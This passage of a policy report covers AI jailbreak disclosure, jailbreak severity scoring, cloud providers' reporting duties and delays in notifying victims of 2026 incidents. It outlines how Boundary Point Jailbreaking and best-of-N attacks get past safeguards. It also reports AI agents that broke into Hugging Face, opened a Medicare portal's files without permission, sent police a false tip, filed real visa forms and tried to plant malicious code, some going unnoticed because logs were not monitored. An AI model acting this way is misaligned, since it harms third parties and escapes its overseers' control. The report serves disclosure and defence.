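Amazon's jailbreak was a vulnerability in this sense. It would also have been a capability of concern if it had shown that Fable 5 could carry out attacks that other models couldn't. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but it isn't publicly known whether Amazon used the agreement when it told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

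Little is known about how much members use the Frontier Model Forum's channel. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how it was implemented unclear. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes the core mechanism as in place and the sharing of material too sensitive to publish as a future step. Six months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

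Sharing is voluntary, and legal concerns may slow it down. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee on 4 June that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share. Eight days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

The agreement also excludes companies outside the Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose model did worst in FAR.AI's tests, is therefore not a party. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, may create a broader exchange. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the foundation had published a proposal, drafted by Nvidia, Hugging Face and others, for a confidential channel called SAFE. The channel would accept reports of security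 incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, and notify the affected parties.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a bug

Correcting a faulty line of code can often remove a bug for good, but blocking a known jailbreak doesn't rule out the next one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, because there are endless ways to phrase a request.

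The proof doesn't show how hard the next jailbreak will be to find, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether a repair is good enough. That difficulty has varied. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that in January 2026 an Anthropic defence survived more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. The next month Britain's AISI developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs no access to a model's inner workings. The attacker takes harmful prompts that the model always refuses and scrambles the text until a few get through. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts an added piece of text to increase the share that gets through, while gradually removing the scrambling, until the prompts work in plain English. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

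A disclosure deadline can't depend on a complete fix. Once the developer has blocked the reported technique and its obvious variations, the finder could reasonably publish a general description while holding back the prompts.

Several companies may need to fix the same flaw. A trick that relies on how language models process text can work on models that have no code in common, and the finder may not have tried them all. If one developer fixes its model and the finder publishes, attackers learn what to try on the others. Software has the same problem when many products use one faulty component. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such cases by contacting every affected company and agreeing on a publication date. The AI industry has only begun to use that service.

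The hardest cases are jailbreaks that expose an ability defenders also need. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits. Professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic can't yet restrict it to people it trusts. It intends to allow much "low-risk dual use" work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks a large share of it to be safe. It tries not to block benign work, such as fixing known flaws.

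Fixing a jailbreak often means moving the line between these groups, which restricts some people on the permitted side. The Resilient Cyber writer was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the classifier switched the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. A developer could stop many jailbreaks this way but end up with a model that security researchers avoid.

### Proposals for a shared reporting desk

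Researchers had proposed ways to handle such findings well before Fable 5. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested a central coordinator that would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities from developers and other finders, then pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare defences. This would be useful even when nobody can remove the capability from the model. For example, a bank could still repair the software that a model is skilled at attacking.

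Two years later, CNAS was still recommending something similar. It wanted CAISI and the NSA to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models and judge the risk before the government chose a response. This process would have given officials most of what they lacked on 12 June.

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers, started from the problems faced by people outside a company who find flaws in its AI systems. According to Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the paper called for legal protection for researchers, a standard way to report flaws and shared infrastructure for passing the reports on. Myers writes in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team also planned a prototype website and a trial of a "Disclosure Coordination Center".

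The website launched on 1 July 2026 as FLARE-AI, an open-source system for sending one report to everyone who needs it. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge that at this demonstration stage it delivers reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to take them. Reports can go to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and other companies affected. The experts can also add the flaw to the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

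This does much to solve the problem of testers having to file five reports for one jailbreak, but it doesn't oblige developers to read the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that could put more pressure on developers by grading each report itself, telling every affected company and the relevant agencies at the same time, and publishing how long each company takes to fix flaws. The clearinghouse would need excellent security because attackers would value a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model.

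### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

A clearinghouse would still need a way to decide which reports are urgent. Software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic and its partners drafted a counterpart for jailbreaks after the export controls, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, "critical". Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

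An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker has to know which answers to trust.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
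- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets 0.

If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or because a fix is unlikely soon, but they may not lower it.

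Anthropic's worked examples include Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used server logging software that let attackers run their own code on the servers. It became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's first scenario, a jailbroken model discovers the flaw at that time, when no other tool could. The jailbreak rates as severe because the capability gain is large. If a model did the same today, the capability gain and the final severity level would both be 0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

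Log4Shell also shows why assessors need the power to raise a score. A technique that found only this flaw would score 0 for breadth, although the flaw alone could have caused enormous damage in 2021. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a further example for each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of database hacking copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

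### What Amazon's finding would score

On the public facts, Amazon's jailbreak would score roughly as follows.

| Axis | Public facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested reproduced the exploit | 0 |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, with no sign that it opened up many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | The prompt was reportedly simple, but the result was a demonstration, not a complete attack | Uncertain |
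| Discoverability | Amazon reported it privately, but found it within two days | Anywhere from 0 to full marks |

Two of the draft's rules conflict in the last row, and the draft doesn't settle which should apply. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code". A jailbreak that simple might as well be public, which scores full marks, but a trusted company had reported it in confidence, which scores 0.

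It makes no difference here, because capability gain decides the result. A finding with a gain of 0 is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Those scores count once the gain is at least 1, and a jailbreak that is easy to use and discover could then be rated much higher.

The score of zero depends on Anthropic's comparison with other models and on considering only the tasks Amazon tried. According to Moussouris, those tasks involved only known or planted flaws. They are a fair test of whether a safeguard fails, but a poor test of whether Fable 5, once past the safeguard, would discover flaws that weaker models miss. To score the technique properly, somebody would have to try the same prompt on software with flaws that are much harder to find, using both Fable 5 and the other models.

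The officials' worry about what else Fable 5 might do concerned that untested part. The scale wouldn't have resolved it on 12 June, but CAISI would have known from the scale which experiment to run.

A zero also doesn't mean that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 put exploit development in the blocked category, but Amazon still got an exploit. Both sides could be right if officials called this a failure and Anthropic called it minor.

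### Weaknesses of the scale

A developer can reasonably use the moving baseline to decide what to fix first. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in Fable 5 mostly inconveniences defenders. CNAS, which has no model to sell, also gives less weight to capabilities that are already available.

But as other models get better at hacking, the same jailbreak gets a lower CJS score, even though the world has become more dangerous. If the baseline includes what attackers can extract from badly protected models, the least careful company also makes jailbreaks of everyone else's models look less serious. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, has a rival score that partly works in the opposite direction, because a jailbreak scores higher the more models and vendors it affects (*Jailbreak Evaluation*). 0DIN's score is more useful for coordinating repairs across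 companies, while CJS is more useful for judging how much danger one jailbreak adds. Any CJS score should at least include a date and a list of the models used for comparison.

Anthropic also led the drafting of a scale that others will use to judge its products, just after a dispute in which the scale's zero-gain rule would have favoured it. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores. It favours moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, though Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want independent experts to hear appeals. An appeal would matter most on capability gain, because a developer can stop the scoring there by choosing comparisons that show no gain. The rule against lowering a score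 offers no protection in that case, because the assessor never calculates a total.

The scale covers only hacking, so it can't rank a jailbreak that gives help with nerve agents. It also leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's customer-service chatbot. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS, as Resilient Cyber recounts. For years US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. CISA has now replaced that approach with one that considers such factors. CNAS's scheme includes some of this context, because it distinguishes jailbreaks that work only for a single reply from those that also work throughout an agent's long task.

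### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, the closest the industry has come to adopting the scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar but found no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member, helped write the new one. The Forum renames three of the axes and scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope determine a jailbreak's severity, ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine its likelihood, and severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical.

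Some of the Forum's definitions are more exact than Anthropic's. To score 3 for scope, a jailbreak must work without a redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. It scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes very expensive computing or special access. Even if a jailbreak scores 0, the Forum says the company should still handle it under its ordinary policies.

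Capability gain still carries the most weight, and the baseline for measuring it still changes. Amazon's finding would again score 0 for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison holds. The top score is for a jailbroken model that can attack about as well as it could with no safeguards. That works for Fable 5, where the whole concern is what the model can do without safeguards, but a small, weak model could also meet that description while giving an attacker nothing new. In that case, the score should presumably be 0.

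The framework still covers only cybersecurity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then, so its members' support for a common scale doesn't yet commit them to using one.

Anthropic has begun to use similar language about its own releases. It states in its documentation for Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" there means CJS-4, the statement does not rule out a jailbreak one level down, which would still be rated high on Anthropic's scale.

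## What cloud providers can see and what they could be made to report

Amazon found the jailbreak by testing Fable 5, which any customer with a good security team could have done. But a cloud provider also owns the machines that models run on, and it often handles users' accounts and logs. What it can learn depends on whether it is renting out computing power, reselling a model or testing one.

### Renting out computing power

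When a developer trains a model on rented chips, the cloud provider already knows who the customer is, which hardware it rents and for how long, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. Even a customer that gives a false name can hardly falsify the billing records.

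A provider can use those records to calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed and by the rental time. A customer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Real training runs stay well below this limit because chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

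Activity patterns also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay steadily busy, and the machines regularly exchange data with each other but have little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues review research in which software trained on such signals could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

A cloud provider normally can't see a customer's code or data, so it can't tell what a model has learned to do. To the provider, a model trained on virus genomes might look much like a translation model of the same size. If the customer runs the model for the public on rented machines, the provider can see how busy the machines are but not what users are asking. It could report that someone had trained a very large model, but it would rarely have grounds to report that the model was dangerous. Heim and colleagues suggest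 that confidential computing, which hides a job's code and data from the machine's owner, might eventually let customers prove selected facts about a model without revealing the rest.

### Reselling and testing models

A provider can see much more when it sells access to a model. For its Bedrock marketplace, Amazon Web Services (AWS) copies each model developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter, as AWS's *Data protection* explains. Anthropic therefore has no access to Bedrock's logs. If a criminal uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS is better placed than Anthropic to notice.

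AWS used to check Bedrock prompts and answers only with software. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that scanned them for harmful content. Bedrock didn't store the text, no employee read it, and developers could receive only the classifiers' statistics.

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring every platform to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Software that checks each prompt separately and then discards it could easily miss the pattern.

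The arrangements for those records have changed repeatedly. At launch, Bedrock customers had to let Amazon share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) noted that some had chosen Bedrock because their data never left it. AWS has since ended the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, its own staff now do the human review that Anthropic requires, and Anthropic receives none of the text.

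Google Cloud also keeps all Fable and Mythos conversations for up to 30 days, and authorised employees may read the ones its software flags. Google Cloud tells customers they must allow sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Google asks for a permission that nobody uses, as is now the case with the old AWS setting.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a third arrangement, for customers such as large banks that have to control who sees their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes logs that stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems scan the logs and send warnings to the customer's staff. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with no data retention, until 31 December 2026 on AWS.

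This arrangement works well if a thief has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank can cut off the account, but it works badly if the customer itself is misusing the model. It also limits what any reporting law could achieve, because a provider can't report content it has agreed not to read.

Privacy is much less of an obstacle when a provider tests a model for its own or its customers' security. The provider writes the prompts itself, keeps every answer and can try the same prompts on the other models it sells. But it usually can't switch off the developer's safeguards or see the developer's test results, so it may find a gap in the safeguards without knowing how much the gap exposes. Anthropic would not know about a test that Amazon ran on Bedrock unless Amazon told it.

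### What the law and contracts require now

No general US federal law requires a cloud provider to report a dangerous capability that it finds in another company's model. State laws on AI incidents put that duty on developers. The closest existing duty is a federal requirement that online services report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. That requirement depends on what a user has done with the service, not on what the model behind it can do.

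The providers' published terms mostly deal with customers. If AWS or Google detects a possible violation, it may ask the customer for an explanation and suspend the account. Neither company promises in its abuse rules to warn a model's developer about a flaw in the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that many hosted models come with the seller's own terms, so customers agree to different terms for different models. Any duty on Amazon to warn Anthropic would have to come from the agreement between the two companies.

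More than 400 people discussed such gaps at a workshop that NIST held on 14 May 2026, less than four weeks before Fable 5's release. ExecutiveGov reports that cloud providers, resellers and developers may each control records that investigators need. Participants wanted contracts to include incident notification clauses, audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. Robert Saul, who runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to security incidents, was on the programme. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, his talk urged organisations to identify before an incident which logs they would need.

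The commitment to preserve evidence may be the most urgent of these because of the 30-day limit. If an agent broke into a company on 1 September and the victim traced it to a Bedrock customer on 10 October, AWS might already have deleted the conversation. A good clause would require the first company that heard of the break-in to tell the others within a day or so, and require all of them to stop deleting records. NIST plans to revise its guidance on incident response and logging, but the workshop's suggestions aren't binding.

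### Earlier proposals for providers as record keepers

Before the present dispute, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, much as banks check who is opening an account.

Heim and colleagues widened this into four roles. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify what customers told regulators, and cut off those who broke the rules. They treated reporting separately. In many cases the provider would keep its records to itself until the government had legal grounds to demand them, but regulators might require immediate reports of some events, such as very large training runs.

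President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very capable model. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Even the full scheme would have missed Amazon's finding. Heim and colleagues left out services that sell access to ready-made models, as Bedrock does. They were trying to stop a developer from training a powerful model without the government noticing, but in June 2026 the government already knew about Fable 5. Billing records can't show what the model would do when somebody got past the classifiers, which is what the government needed to know.

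Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that going further and forcing providers to open encrypted customer data raises problems under the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and restrict government searches. Lu compares some schemes to the old fight over encryption backdoors. The objection is much weaker against requiring providers to report their own test results, which contain no customer secrets.

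### Three duties from other industries

Nuclear suppliers, banks and hospitals have to report dangers or suspicions that arise in their ordinary business. The nuclear rule, 10 CFR Part 21, covers companies that supply safety-related parts as well as the plants that use them. The table gives the long-standing terms of each US duty.

| | Nuclear suppliers | Banks | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defect or breach of the rules that could create a substantial safety hazard | A transaction of at least $5,000 that the bank suspects involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury |
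| Deadline | Up to 60 days to evaluate; once a responsible officer has the result, 2 days for a first notice and 30 for a written report | 30 days from detection, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect | 10 working days |
| Recipient | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN | The manufacturer; also the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if someone died |
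| Safe harbour | No general one for the company | Broad protection from lawsuits over the report | Private litigants generally can't use the report in court |
| Is the party reported on told? | Usually, because the commission publishes reports | No; telling the customer about the report is illegal | Yes, the manufacturer receives the report |

Suppose a provider's testers discover that a hosted model, given the right prompt, writes working attacks on the software that runs water pumps. They have tried this only in a laboratory, and nobody has been hurt.

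The nuclear rule fits this case best because it applies before an accident happens. The provider would have to evaluate what it had found and report it if the hazard was substantial. A responsible officer who knowingly failed to do so could face a personal penalty. Under the nuclear rule, a supplier that can't do the evaluation itself must tell its customers about the problem within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it. An AI version could require a provider in that position to send its finding to the developer and CAISI, which are more likely than the provider to know what the model can do without its safeguards.

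Two features would need to change. Sixty days is far too long when an attacker might find the same prompt in two days. The provider should send a short notice at once and complete the evaluation later. Regulators would also have to withhold the details of a jailbreak until the developer had a fix, which isn't necessary for a cracked valve.

Under a version of the banking rule, suspicion would be enough for a report, and the provider would have strong protection if the developer sued it for breach of contract. However, the secrecy would cause problems. A bank may discuss the underlying facts but not reveal that it has filed a report. The provider could likewise send the developer its research on the water-pump attack but could not say that officials also had it. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty over Amazon's research on 12 June.

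Secrecy makes more sense if the report is about a customer. A provider that notices a customer using the model to attack real water pumps has good reason not to warn the customer that the police are involved. A law covering both cases would therefore need separate rules for dangerous models and dangerous users.

Under the hospital rule, a cloud provider would not have to report the water-pump case, because hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that haven't hurt anyone. The rule would require a report if an agent running on the provider's machines shut down a real pumping station and people were injured. The provider would then have to tell the developer, and report any deaths directly to the government as well.

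Amazon probably would not have had to report its finding under the hospital or nuclear model. Nobody was hurt, and if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, an evaluation would have found no substantial new hazard. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also thought the results were far from dangerous. Amazon might have had to report under the banking model, because it could reasonably have suspected a wider problem before anyone had checked.

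None of the three deadlines would have made Amazon act faster, but a reporting law would have changed where the finding went and in what form. The most useful combination of these rules would use the nuclear industry's trigger for reporting, protect the provider from lawsuits as banking law does, and ensure that the developer receives a copy of the report, as device makers do.

### Reporting on a business partner

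A cloud provider with a reporting duty would have to judge a company in which it may own shares. Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). By then Amazon had invested about $18 billion, up from the $13 billion reported in June. Amazon expected to hold 14.7% of Anthropic after the share sale and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

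Most of this money gives a provider a reason to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Cloud providers also earn a fee on each sale of Claude, which was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to an estimate in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If a report led to a model being taken off the market, Amazon could lose both investment gains and fees.

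Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing power through 2036, whether or not it uses that computing power. Amazon could therefore report a flaw without putting most of that income at immediate risk, unless the damage to Anthropic threatened its ability to pay. Anthropic also can't easily retaliate against a company whose data centres it needs.

Competition creates the opposite motive, since Amazon and Google both sell rival models. An outsider can't tell which motive is stronger in a given case, and perhaps the provider's own executives can't either. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its dependence on a few partners could create conflicts of interest, although its stated concern is access to computing power.

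A legal duty to report would help by leaving providers less choice. If the law specified which test results to report, a provider would break it by staying silent about a company it had invested in, and could cite it when reporting a competitor. Providers should also have to declare their financial interests when they report, and run the same prompts on their own models. Amazon could have run the prompts on its own models within hours, and the results would have given officials some evidence of how unusual Fable 5 was.

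Most cloud providers with relevant information about an AI company have a stake in it. Accepting reports only from providers with no stake would be simpler, but it would leave those providers out. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first half of 2026, and all three are investors in it.

### Too many reports, or too few

Banks face penalties for failing to report a suspicious customer and almost none for reporting an innocent one, so they file many reports. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of a bank's reports. Banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and investigators also search the database without contacting the bank, so that figure understates how useful the reports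 are. The economist Előd Takáts has modelled the incentive to over-report as a problem of "crying wolf", in which higher fines for missed reports can leave investigators with less information.

AI providers could produce a similar flood if they had to report everything their software flagged. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the result goes to a regulator. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 large computing jobs deserve a report, and the software misjudges 5% of those jobs and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50. Errors would be a bigger problem with conversations, because there are vastly more of them and because a security engineer fixing a program can look a lot like a criminal attacking it. Many of the mistaken reports would also contain an innocent customer's confidential work.

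Hospitals, by contrast, sometimes fail to report harm. In 2016 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after safety scares over devices that had spread infections and cancer. It found that some had not sent required reports of deaths and serious injuries, and that some lacked adequate reporting procedures. A hospital has to notice that the device, rather than the illness, may have harmed the patient, and it gains little by reporting this. A cloud provider might have the same difficulty tracing damage to an AI agent.

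Reports of findings from a provider's own tests are much less likely to overwhelm the people who read them. Few companies host the most advanced models, and their testers can reproduce a result and compare it with results from other models before filing a full report. A small team at CAISI could probably read every such report from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it could never read every conversation their classifiers flag.

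## How long developers took to tell those affected in 2026

During 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly reached systems belonging to organisations that had no part in the test. Whoever ran the test had the logs. Many of the affected organisations noticed nothing until someone at the developer read the logs, understood them and got in touch.

### What happened and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking a hacking test. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files without permission, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

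Two of Anthropic's cases involved web forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up sighting in an unsolved murder (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website.

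Other cases happened in hacking tests involving Irregular, a security firm that works for several AI developers. Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, Google's Gemini into those of three companies and Meta's Muse Spark into those of one. Irregular said the breaches it had reported to developers were all part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In a separate test by Britain's AISI, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

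The first table gives five dates for each case. Australian dates are in Australian time.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to affected party | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; no date for OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
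| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Same email; signals agency learned 15 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation not reached | No date given | 30 July |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police 7 October; no date for the White House | 9 October |
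| Anthropic: visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | No date given | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date given | No date given | 18 September |
| Meta: one company | No date given | Probably late July | No date given | No date given | 5 August |
| AISI: open-source project | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | AISI is part of government | 4 August |

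The second table shows each date as a lag from the first day of the event. Where only the month is known, the lag is a range.

| Case | Who found it | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 10 days | 1 day | 11 days | 7 days (Hugging Face), 12 days (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days | 97 days |
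| Anthropic: earliest of the three intrusions | Anthropic | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days | 91–120 days |
| Police tip | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | 83 days |
| Visa form, May | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | 130–160 days | 131–161 days |
| Visa forms, August | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | 38–68 days | 39–69 days |
| Google | Irregular | 2–3 months | Unknown | Unknown | 110–140 days |
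| Meta | Probably Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI | AISI | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 days | Up to 10 days | 10 days |

The Australian dates are the best documented. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The visa dates come from a State Department official cited in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

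TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security company Mitiga, had already given slightly different versions of some of these delays: 72 days for Philadelphia, 84 for Australia and roughly four months for Google. The 72-day figure is correct, but it covers only the time until Anthropic found the tip, and the police were not told for another nine days.

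TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) also uses the 84-day figure. The count seems to run from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

The four-month figure for Google runs from May until the company confirmed the breaches to the press. Google had known about them since late July. It says it told the three companies, but not when it did so. The figure therefore measures how long the public waited, and the companies may have heard much sooner.

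### Why detection took so long

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came from late detection. The earliest of the three intrusions that Anthropic reported in July went unnoticed for about three months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began a review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. The company acknowledges that it would have found the problem sooner if it had monitored the logs during the tests.

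AISI needed at most three days because its security team was monitoring outgoing traffic and saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this general monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that a system built to watch the test could have blocked it. The maintainer also spotted the malicious code and refused it, but could not have known that a British government laboratory was running the agent.

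Many of the other discoveries can be traced back to Hugging Face, which detected its intruder without outside help and reported the breach publicly on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert on 19 July about odd activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

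OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had been investigating its own side of the same break-in, and they had spoken three days earlier without realising it.

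OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, which is how Google learned of the Gemini case. OpenAI searched billions of its own test and training runs and had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. Some of these cases might still be unknown if Hugging Face had quietly repaired its servers, which is a good reason to publish early even when the victim has already dealt with the damage.

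Searching old logs is unreliable. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed an intrusion from January, which the company found only in August.

The detection dates are also less certain than they look, because each is the day a company says it understood what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Acting on them might have prevented the break-in. In a letter, Representative Casar's office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, and complains that Anthropic did not answer the question the first time.

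The affected organisations were mostly worse at detecting the incidents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, hadn't either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would look into why. The Philadelphia police stopped the false tip because a filter marked it as spam, but nobody there knew that an AI model had written it.

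### From discovery to notice

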